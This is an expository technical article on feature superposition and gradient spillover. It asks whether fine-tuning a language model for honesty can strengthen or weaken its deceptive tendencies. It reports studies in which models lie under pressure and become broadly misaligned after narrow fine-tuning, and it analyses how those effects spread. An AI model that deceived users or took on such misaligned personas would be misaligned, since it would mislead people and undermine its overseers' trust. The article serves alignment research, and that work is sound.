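# Feature overlap and whether training can strengthen one AI disposition alone

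## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model keeps track of a very large number of properties of the text it processes, probably many more than it has separate places to store them, so the properties have to share storage. Researchers first became interested in this feature overlap because it makes neural networks hard to interpret. It also matters for training because, if two behaviours depend on the same storage, training a model towards one may unintentionally change the other. That would matter a good deal if the two were honesty and deception.

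A developer who wants a model to answer honestly can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small amount of chosen data. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making models honest across a range of test settings in which the models lie, meaning they produce statements they believe to be false. Two of the best methods were fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and prompting the model to be honest. The developer could also reward honesty directly through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own output and strengthens whatever led to the high scores.

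Suppose this works and the rewarded answers become more honest. The tendency to deceive may have weakened everywhere, as the developer hopes. It may have weakened only in conversations like the ones used for training. Or it may have grown in situations that training did not cover, because training strengthened something that also helps with deception, such as keeping careful track of what the user believes. The question is whether the way networks store features makes such side effects unavoidable or only possible.

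Honesty and deceptiveness are dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations. One true answer is weak evidence of an honest disposition, since the model may have had no reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty from accuracy and found that most leading models of early 2025 scored well on tests of truthfulness yet showed a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Deceptiveness is also hard to measure. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to make models less deceptive over whole conversations, also compared five measures of deception with human ratings. A count of falsehoods correlated with the ratings at 0.609, and a measure the paper named belief misalignment correlated at 0.788. Whether a study finds that deception fell therefore depends partly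 on which measure it used.

### What training acts on

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in Google DeepMind's open *Gemma 2* family (Gemma Team, 2024), has 26 layers, each of which produces 2,304 activations per token. It is far smaller than the frontier models of 2026, but much of the experimental work on feature overlap uses open models much closer to its size.

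One can treat the 2,304 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's own state, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog, that the network represents as a direction. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The term "feature" is less precisely defined than the mathematics around it suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three possible definitions, wrote with one of them in mind and warned against settling on any too early.

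When several features are present at once, the activations are their sum, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i (an arrow of length one) and fᵢ is its strength. To read feature i back, a later layer can take the dot product of h with wᵢ, which gives

fᵢ + Σ fⱼ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), with the sum running over every other feature j.

The cosine measures the overlap between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The sum is interference, the part of one feature's readout that comes from other active features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular.

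*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular, and that two different features can have almost the same storage direction. If the storage and reading vectors all have length close to one, however, each feature's two directions must nearly coincide and different features must lie nearly at right angles.

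A model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns one set of activations into the next. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion of them. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Each gradient step calculates how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, ∇L(θ) is the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size.

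Fine-tuning consists of more such steps after the main training. The Gemma Team fine-tuned their model first on prompts paired with responses, and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network they had trained on labelled preferences. The update rule does not confine a step to the weights behind honest answers, so a training step aimed at one feature or behaviour can also change another, an effect called spillover.

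### Why features share directions

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues named the storage of more features than dimensions superposition. They acknowledged that others had speculated about it before. It is closely related to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. Their contribution was to show it happening in a network small enough to inspect completely.

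The input to this toy network is a list of n numbers, each of which plays the part of one feature. Each number is zero with some fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W to squeeze it into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to rebuild the original list from those m numbers:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

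Here the columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable offsets (biases), and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training penalises the squared difference between x and x′, more heavily for features the experimenters marked as more important.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When all of them were usually present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU kept only as many features as it had dimensions, whatever the sparsity. A larger version, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, behaved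 much like the small ones.

The pentagon shows why the ReLU is useful. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the more distant ones are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the raw readouts of its two neighbours are 0.31 and those of the other two are −0.81, although all four features are absent. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero without changing the active feature's readout. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readouts to zero too, but it also lowers the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.69. Training has to balance filtering out the noise against preserving the signal.

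Sparsity matters because a feature interferes with others only when it is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through the smallest case. Two independent features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. This is exact when at most one feature is present. If both are present, they cancel, so h is zero and both readouts are zero, just as they would be if neither feature were present.

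If each feature is present with probability p, the cancellation happens with probability p², so the total expected error is 2p². A network that stored one feature perfectly and dropped the other would have an expected error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and much better for rare features. At p = 0.01, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. This advantage depends on the ReLU, because the best purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

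Features that overlap interfere with each other when both are active at once. Rare, independent features are seldom active together, but a situation that gives a model a reason to lie could plausibly activate features related to both honesty and deception. Toy networks also arrange correlated features differently from independent ones.

Current definitions require more than having more features than dimensions. Under the one Shi and colleagues adopt, every feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A decoder is any fixed procedure for reading features out of the activations. Whether a set meets the definition can depend on the decoder, since the pair of features above meets a strict accuracy standard with a ReLU but not without one.

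It is uncertain how far the toy results apply to language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They chose their network's features in advance and used a loss that penalized errors in reconstructing them. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and nobody has a list of its features.

### Mixed neurons and overlapping directions

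A neuron is one coordinate of the activations at a layer that applies a function such as the ReLU to each coordinate separately. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, but Lawrence Chan (2024) objects to this in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. As evidence that polysemanticity is very common, Chan cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

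Neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. Suppose one feature lies along the first neuron, in the direction (1, 0), and another along the second, in the direction (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The dot product of the directions is still zero, so a readout along either one picks up nothing from the other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement with no information lost.

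Neurons can also respond to several features for reasons other than superposition. Shi and colleagues describe work in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron even though the network had a spare dimension for each. Chan raises the possibility that some features do not correspond to directions at all, though he guessed that superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity people observe. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model each explanation accounts for.

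Evidence that honesty and deception are entangled therefore has to come from the directions themselves, or from how intervening on one behaviour affects the other. A neuron that responds to both honest and deceptive text is not enough to show it.

### How much overlap chance produces

The natural baseline for any measured overlap is the overlap between two directions picked at random. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives its size in an appendix. If we rotate the space so that the first direction is the first axis, the cosine between the two directions is the first coordinate of the second. The second direction has length one, so the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, and since all coordinates have the same distribution, each square averages 1/n. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√n, and its average is zero because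 positive and negative values are equally likely.

For 384 dimensions this gives a typical overlap of about 0.051, or an angle within roughly 3° of perpendicular. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applies the same rule to 768 dimensions, gets a standard deviation of 0.036, and notes that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so its typical overlap is 1/48, or about 0.02. Wider models have even less overlap, with about 0.015 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which has 4,608 dimensions.

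Some pairs of features will overlap more than the typical pair. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) gives a formula for the largest overlap between a given direction and any of K random ones, which is about √(2 log K)/√n. With a million random directions in 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.11, five times the typical value. Small overlaps also add up. If a hundred other features are active at equal strength, and their overlaps with the feature of interest are independent and of random sign, the interference is about 0.2 of one feature's strength.

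The 1/√n rule describes random directions. Training doesn't place directions at random, so the rule is useful as a baseline for comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, a cosine of 0.02 between an honesty direction and a deception direction would be no more than chance produces. A cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 would be 24 standard deviations from zero, and would need an explanation based on what the model had learned.

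### Two claims to test

Researchers have to find the directions behind two dispositions before they can compare them. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a dictionary feature. It is an estimate of one of the model's own features, and it can be wrong, for example when the SAE splits one feature into several.

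The first claim to test is that overlap ties dispositions together. In its strong form, honest and deceptive tendencies share so much of activation space that any gradient step that strengthens or weakens one does the same to the other. The toy model makes some link of this kind plausible, but the 1/√n rule makes it doubtful that accidental overlap between two features would produce a strong one. Any link that turns up could instead come from a shared mechanism, meaning a feature or computation that both behaviours use. For example, a model has to represent the truth both to report it honestly and to lie knowingly. Training that sharpened this representation could move both dispositions even in a network with more dimensions than it needs.

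The second claim is that dictionary features are clean enough for training to select them one by one. The most suggestive evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026), which studied models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on something narrow. Wang et al. used sparse autoencoders to compare the activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several "misaligned persona" features, including a toxic persona feature that controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other. A feature with that much control might be a selectable unit, a component that training can strengthen or weaken separately from its rivals. But a feature can control a behaviour without being the only thing that training changed, and the second claim requires that training be able to change the feature without changing its rivals.

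## How a gradient step on one behaviour changes another

Whether overlap ties two dispositions together depends on how far a training step aimed at one moves the other. The calculation for a single step is short. The simplest version considers only the activations and uses only the overlap between the two feature directions. A fuller version tracks the weights, which are what training changes, and its result also depends on the prompts.

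### A push on the activations

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, derived the simple version to explain emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on something as narrow as insecure code. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the activations h a distance α along dᵢ, the direction of an insecure-code feature. The readout of another feature j is the dot product of h with its direction dⱼ, so it changes by

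Δfⱼ = α (dⱼ · dᵢ).

The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions, so a push of 0.5 along one feature raises the readout of a feature with overlap 0.2 by 0.1. The same push does not change the readout of a perpendicular feature, and it lowers the readout of a feature pointing the opposite way by 0.5. Minegishi and colleagues call this effect gradient spillover and suggest that training on insecure code strengthens harmful features because those features lie nearby. They measure the relevant overlaps in open models.

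The published derivation contains a sign error. It sets the change in h equal to the gradient ∂L/∂h, which points towards higher loss. Training moves in the opposite direction, so the change should be −η ∂L/∂h. If strengthening the insecure-code feature lowers the loss, the gradient points along −dᵢ and the activations move along +dᵢ, as intended. The spillover is still proportional to the overlap, but the sign determines whether a neighbouring feature grows or shrinks, so α must be positive for the explanation to work.

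The derivation also makes the simplifying assumption that the same vector detects a feature and writes it into the activations. An SAE normally learns an encoder for detecting and a decoder for writing, and the two can differ. If eⱼ is the direction that detects feature j and dᵢ is the direction that writes feature i, the change in feature j is α (eⱼ · dᵢ), and the overlap between the two features' writing directions may not be an accurate estimate of it.

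It also uses one SAE dictionary for the model before and after fine-tuning, so it cannot detect changes in a feature's direction. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation* that narrow fine-tuning changes these directions, because it repeatedly activates the same few features together and their directions merge. This limitation matters little over one small step.

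Training changes the weights, and the same weight change moves the activations of different prompts by different amounts. The most consequential simplification is to assume that training pushes on the activations directly.

### The same step in the weights

Take a single linear layer, which multiplies its input activations h by a matrix of weights W to give the output Wh. Let δ be the output push, the direction in which a small movement of the output would lower the loss fastest. The weight in row a and column b multiplies the b-th input and adds the result to the a-th output, so a gradient step raises it by η δₐ h_b. For the whole matrix,

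ΔW = η δ hᵀ,

which is a table of every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of h.

Now give the layer a different input, h′. The new weights change its output by ΔW h′ = η δ (h · h′), so the readout of feature j changes by

Δfⱼ = η (dⱼ · δ)(h · h′).

Spillover is the output overlap times the input overlap, scaled by the step size. If h′ equals h and has length one, the input overlap is 1. If the push also points along dᵢ, the formula reduces to the activation formula, with α = η. The activation formula therefore describes how a step affects the prompt it was trained on, or another prompt that gives the layer the same input.

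The change on every other prompt still points along δ, and only its size and sign depend on the input. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high similarity between the activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning caused on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. A single shared update direction would produce this similarity, but a deep model receives a separate update at every layer, so the similarity does not establish the cause.

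A numerical example makes the two overlaps easier to compare. Suppose the step size is 0.5, the push points exactly along the target feature, and the second feature has an output overlap of 0.2 with the target. One prompt matches the training prompt, and another has an input overlap of 0.3 with it. Every readout starts at zero, and a later unit responds to each readout only when it exceeds 0.05, like a ReLU with a bias of −0.05.

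| Feature | Prompt | Change in readout | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Matching | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Target | Different | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Other | Matching | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Other | Different | 0.03 | 0 |

On the different prompt, the threshold removes the spillover and still lets the target through. On the matching prompt, it only halves the spillover. A threshold like this makes superposition workable in the toy network by filtering out noise, and it also gives some protection during training.

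The threshold gives less protection when the other feature is already active. If that feature has a readout of 0.4, adding 0.03 raises the later unit from 0.35 to 0.38, so the whole spill passes through. Features related to deception may well be active whenever a model has a reason to lie, which is when the protection matters most.

Small spills also add up. Suppose a step combines many training examples, each of which spills 0.03 onto the other feature. If the spills all have the same sign, two are enough to cross the threshold, and a hundred move the readout by 3. If their signs are random, the typical total grows with the square root of their number, so three give about 0.052 and a hundred give about 0.3.

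Training usually averages the loss over a batch of examples, which divides each example's contribution by the batch size. With a hundred examples, the total spill falls to 0.03 if the signs agree and to about 0.003 if they are random. The target still moves by 0.5 if all hundred examples push it the same way on similar prompts. Averaging keeps what the examples have in common and cancels most of the rest, so spillover matters mainly when it recurs across examples.

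### Gradients that point the same way

The formula for one layer is a special case of a rule that covers the whole network. Let g_D be the gradient, with respect to all the weights, of the log-probability that the model gives to a training text D. Let g_Q be the same thing for another text Q, such as a deceptive answer to some unrelated question. A gradient step on D adds η g_D to the weights, and the log-probability of Q changes by approximately

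η (g_Q · g_D).

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on D makes Q more likely. If they are perpendicular, it has almost no effect, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes Q less likely. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the exact change as a main term, determined by the step size and the inner product of the gradients, plus a remainder that depends on how sharply the log-probability of Q curves along the step. Halving the step size halves the main term and cuts the remainder to about a quarter, so the main term dominates when steps are small.

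In a linear layer, each gradient is a table of products like the one above. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing gives (δ_Q · δ_D)(h_Q · h_D), which is again output overlap times input overlap. For a real model, the total is the sum of this quantity over every layer and every pair of tokens in the two texts.

The neural tangent kernel is the part of this inner product that comes from the network itself rather than from the tokens it is learning to predict. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot et al., 2018) introduced it. The kernel measures how far a weight change that alters the output on one input also alters the output on another. In the full formula, it is multiplied on each side by a residual, which is the difference between the token that occurs and the probabilities the model had assigned. If the model already gives the training token a probability near one, the residual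 is close to zero and the step changes almost nothing, including any other behaviour. Training on honest answers that a model already gives with confidence should therefore cause little spillover.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the effect is symmetric for a single step of plain gradient descent. A step on an honest answer would change the log-probability of a deceptive answer by as much as a step on the deceptive answer, at the same learning rate, would change that of the honest one. Developers seldom use plain gradient descent, however. Adam, a very common alternative, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. On the first step this reduces every gradient to its sign, so the symmetry need not hold.

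An example with two weights shows how Adam can change the effect of training one behaviour on another. Let g_D be (1, −0.1) and g_Q be (1, 2). Their inner product is 0.8, so a plain step on either behaviour makes the other more likely. Adam's first step on D points along (1, −1), whose inner product with g_Q is −1, so it makes Q less likely. Adam's first step on Q points along (1, 1) and still makes D more likely. The benefit is now one-sided, although the features and their directions are the same.

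The classical theory of the kernel assumes much more than the single-step rule, which needs only the expansion above. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the theory's assumptions, which include infinitely wide layers, an infinitesimal learning rate, plain stochastic gradient descent, and weights that barely move from their starting values. Predicting a whole run from a single kernel would require the kernel to stay nearly fixed. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) cites work suggesting that late fine-tuning comes close to this in many architectures, though not all.

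Researchers have computed these inner products in real models, and the results show why a control is necessary. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, and measured a margin, defined as the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers on questions unrelated to the training data. The first Adam step on insecure code raised this margin, and the cosine between the step and the margin's gradient was 0.0192. The first step on ordinary, harmless chat gave a higher cosine, 0.0233, and insecure code scrambled so that it no longer fitted its prompts gave 0.0316. A random direction gave about 0.000003.

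All real text pushed this model slightly towards the misaligned answers, for reasons that Nadaf did not identify. Anyone who had measured only the insecure code would have found a link thousands of times larger than chance and might have drawn the wrong conclusion. The informative comparison is with the same code presented as teaching material for a security course, and it showed a consistent but small effect. The insecure code raised the margin more than the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, and the average difference was about 7% of the rise that the two had in common.

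*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar control. The researchers took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and scored each by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. A randomly chosen insecure example outscored a randomly chosen secure one 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model and 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, compared with 50% by chance. Both models were already misaligned, and the method uses only the last four blocks of layers. The results show that insecure code and harmful answers end up affecting the same weights, but not whether this overlap caused the misalignment.

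### Three ways for a step to spread

A gradient inner product measures how strongly two behaviours are linked but does not show why. The cause of the link determines what would weaken it, including whether giving the model more capacity would help.

A gradient step on one feature may move another because superposition makes their directions overlap by chance. If the directions are no closer than random ones, this effect is tiny. In Gemma 2 2B, where random directions typically overlap by 1/48, an input overlap and an output overlap of that size would together move the other feature 1/2,304 as far as the target. If the target moved by 0.5, the other feature would move by about 0.0002. It would take about 230 such effects of the same sign to cross a threshold of 0.05, or about 53,000 of random sign. Doubling the width of the layer would halve the effect.

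Some of the overlap between trained features is useful to the network. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange their directions so that each one's interference adds to the other's signal, which improves the readout. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that how much two features interfere depends on how they occur in the data as well as on the angle between them. Two features that never appear together can overlap substantially with little interference. So a cosine of 0.2 between an honesty direction and a deception direction could come from crowding or from a learned relationship between the two. In either case, training on one would also affect the other, but there is reason to expect a wider model to remove only the overlap caused by crowding.

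The link may instead come from a shared mechanism, such as the representation of truth that honest answers and deliberate lies both depend on. Suppose all features have perpendicular directions, and training on honest answers raises the readout of the truth feature by 0.1. A later component that produces honest answers reads this feature with a weight of 1, and one that produces lies reads it with a weight of 0.6. The input to the honest component then rises by 0.1 and the input to the deceptive one by 0.06. This ratio doesn't depend on how many dimensions the model has.

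Shared features can also raise the input overlap. If two prompts each activate two equally strong, perpendicular features and share one of them, their input overlap is 0.5, far more than chance would give. When two behaviours arise in similar situations, as honesty and deception often do, much of their input overlap probably comes from features that the situations really share.

Nadaf's experiments on the same 14-billion-parameter model favour a shared mechanism as the explanation for emergent misalignment. Nadaf tested two accounts. In the first, the model treats bad training data as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating, and revises a representation that it already uses everywhere. In the second, misalignment spreads as a by-product of optimisation, because some of the weight changes that serve the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted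 a small set of "persona" directions by comparing the model's activations on identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one.

The directions extracted from four unrelated subject areas overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. Fine-tuning on bad data normally made 27.7% of the model's answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. This is good evidence that the link existed before training, but weaker evidence that anyone can break it without other effects, because the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

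In a companion experiment, Nadaf removed the same persona directions from the weight gradient, so that the matrices being trained could not write along them. In the layer formula, this sets those matrices' output overlap with the directions to zero. Broad misalignment was still 26.6%, against 26.7% without the change. Nadaf concluded that fine-tuning writes the disposition through other weight directions, which none of the tested methods isolated. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they are not exactly comparable. Even so, blocking these directions in the weights evidently did not prevent misalignment, although they matter a great deal in the activations.

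The remaining route is through later layers. Attention and further weight matrices can turn a push along dᵢ at one layer into a change along dⱼ, even if the two directions are perpendicular. For a small push, the effect on feature j at a later layer is eⱼ · J dᵢ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the later layers' output with respect to their input. The reverse effect, eᵢ · J dⱼ, can be different, so pushing on i can change j even if pushing on j does not change i.

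Nonlinear layers also make J depend on the prompt. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which responds only when features a and b are strong together. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.8, its output is 0.3, and raising a by 0.1 raises the output to 0.4. With b at 0.2, the output is zero before and after. A training step that strengthened a would therefore change the behaviour that depends on this unit when b is strong, but not when b is weak. A test that covered only prompts where b is weak would miss the change.

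Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found signs of this route in three open models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the weights stay fixed, which isolates how the later layers respond to the change. They steered one behaviour at a time and scored the effect on 67 behaviours. In 18% to 26% of the pairs that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

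The overlap between two directions is symmetric, so it can't account for pairs with asymmetric side effects. The cosine between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best similarity measure tested explained 23%. Some of the asymmetry may arise during text generation, since each word the model writes becomes input for the next and the judge scored complete answers. Still, these figures are a strong reason not to use the activation formula to predict behaviour. It predicts the change in a readout at one layer, and the model does much more computation between that layer and the finished answer.

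### Connections that exist only because features share space

Overlap affects both features and the connections between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note by researchers at Anthropic, examines the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues' toy network. Virtual weights are the effective connections from each input feature to each output feature, obtained by multiplying the matrices in between. In the pentagon arrangement, these weights are the overlaps between the five feature directions.

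The twenty connections between different features exist only because the features share space. A network with five dimensions could have set them all to zero. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. These weights do carry signals, which the network then has to filter out.

The virtual weight connecting input feature k to output feature j is eⱼ · W dₖ, so a gradient step on one example changes it by η (eⱼ · δ)(h · dₖ). The step changes every connection whose output feature overlaps with the push δ and whose input feature overlaps with the example's activations h, regardless of which one the developer wanted to strengthen. Connections also far outnumber the parameters that control them. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* counted about 331 million virtual weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters,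 or more than a hundred per parameter.

If researchers could separate the interference weights from the functional ones, they could check whether a link between two dispositions runs through a connection that the model needs. Olah and colleagues define interference either as the difference between the network's virtual weights and those of an ideal network with room for every feature, or as the weights that could be deleted without raising the loss. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because a dictionary of ten million features has a hundred trillion possible feature-to-feature connections, and each would need its own test.

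A weight's size is an unreliable guide to whether it is functional or interference, though it would be much easier to use. Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The functional weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. When they gave the network a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that each depended on several inputs, many interference weights were as large as functional ones. They asked readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and to place low confidence in its claims.

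The study of the one-layer language model found the same overlap in a network trained on real text. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" was to "utions", which never follows it in the training data. Whenever that weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. The model had both helpful and harmful weights of every size. Most of the harmful ones did little damage because other paths through the network reliably outweighed them. Deleting the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss, measured in nats, by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1.

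That measure of effect worked much better than size, but the weights formed a continuum instead of two distinct groups, and some of those with large effects were harmful. A single weight also tends to help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether it helps on balance. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested a more elaborate method for ranking the weights on a version of the toy network and found a subset that gave a lower loss than the full network. Finding such a subset in a large language model would be much harder. A perfect list of the model's features would not remove the problem, because the connections between them would still have to pass through the same few dimensions.

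Any such sorting also holds only for the text on which researchers measured it. A connection between two features that seldom appear together has little effect on ordinary text, so it looks safe to ignore. But fine-tuning on a narrow subject can repeatedly activate both features together. According to Chen and colleagues, this is how such fine-tuning degrades abilities unrelated to that subject.

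## When shared directions make two tendencies rise together and when they oppose them

Spillover between two features grows with their overlap, which can be negative. A training step that strengthens honesty could therefore strengthen deception, weaken it or leave it unchanged. The outcome depends largely on how earlier training arranged the two directions.

### The sign of the overlap

Suppose the target feature lies along (1, 0) in a two-dimensional activation space, and a training step moves the activations on some prompt 0.5 along that direction, from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.5). The target's readout rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The effect on a second feature's readout depends on that feature's direction.

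| Second feature's direction | Overlap with target | Readout before | Readout after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.82 | +0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

A training step that strengthens the target feature also strengthens a second feature if their overlap is positive, leaves it unchanged if the overlap is zero, and weakens it if the overlap is negative. A step that weakened the target would reverse every sign in the last column.

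A ReLU after the readout turns negative values into zero. With an overlap of −0.6, training pushes the second feature's readout just below zero, so the feature switches off. With an overlap of −1, the readout was already negative, so the ReLU outputs zero both before and after training. Training on one feature can therefore suppress an opposing feature only on prompts where the opposing feature is active.

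When two features point in exactly opposite directions, one has to be suppressed before the other can become active. Suppose an honesty feature and a deception feature share one dimension, with honesty positive and deception negative, and the activation starts at −0.6. A push of 0.5 towards honesty moves it to −0.1, which reduces deception from 0.6 to 0.1 but leaves honesty at zero. A second push of 0.5 moves the activation to 0.4 and makes the honesty feature active.

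These cases describe one prompt at a time. To get the changes on another prompt, the layer formula multiplies both features' changes by that prompt's input overlap with the training prompt, which can also be negative. Suppose the feature directions overlap by −0.6 and the step size is 0.5. On the training prompt, honesty rises by 0.5 and deception falls by 0.3. On a prompt with an input overlap of −0.3, honesty falls by 0.15 and deception rises by 0.09. The features move in opposite directions on both prompts, but training towards honesty has strengthened deception on the second.

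### How training arranges related features

Toy networks give some idea of whether overlap will be positive or negative. Elhage and colleagues used data in which some features always appeared together and others never did. Training usually placed features that appeared together at right angles. When there was too little room for that, it placed them side by side, with positive overlap, and when there was even less room, it merged them into a single direction. Features that never appeared together tended to overlap, most often negatively.

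If two features are always present together at strength 1 and overlap by 0.5, each reads 1.5, which is too high but still shows that the feature is present. If they pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel, as in the earlier two-feature example. Features that are never present together can't cancel this way, so they can point in opposite directions without harm.

Strengthening one feature has no direct effect on features perpendicular to it. In a larger toy network with two sets of correlated features, the features within each set ended up nearly perpendicular to one another. Side-by-side features rise together. In the extreme case, two features a and b merge, and the network keeps only their shared component, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference between them. Training then cannot strengthen one without the other unless it first teaches the network to tell them apart.

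*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tested how networks place features with more realistic correlations. In its simplest experiment, a ReLU network compressed twelve features whose correlations ran in a cycle, so each tended to appear with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. Neighbours in an even circle of twelve are 30° apart and overlap by 0.87. With six to ten dimensions, the network placed features in opposite pairs, and neighbours that had overlapped strongly became perpendicular or opposite. As the number of dimensions approached twelve, each feature got its own dimension. The data were the same throughout, so co-occurrence alone does not determine the sign of the overlap.

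The main experiments used the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia text, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each word was a feature, which was present if the word appeared in a block of text. In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights, because storing correlated words together requires smaller weights. In the idealised case, the sum of squared weights is about equal to the number of dimensions when correlated words are stored together, and to the number of words when each word is stored separately and the noise is filtered out. Developers commonly train language models with the same penalty, which is one reason to expect positive overlap between related features in them.

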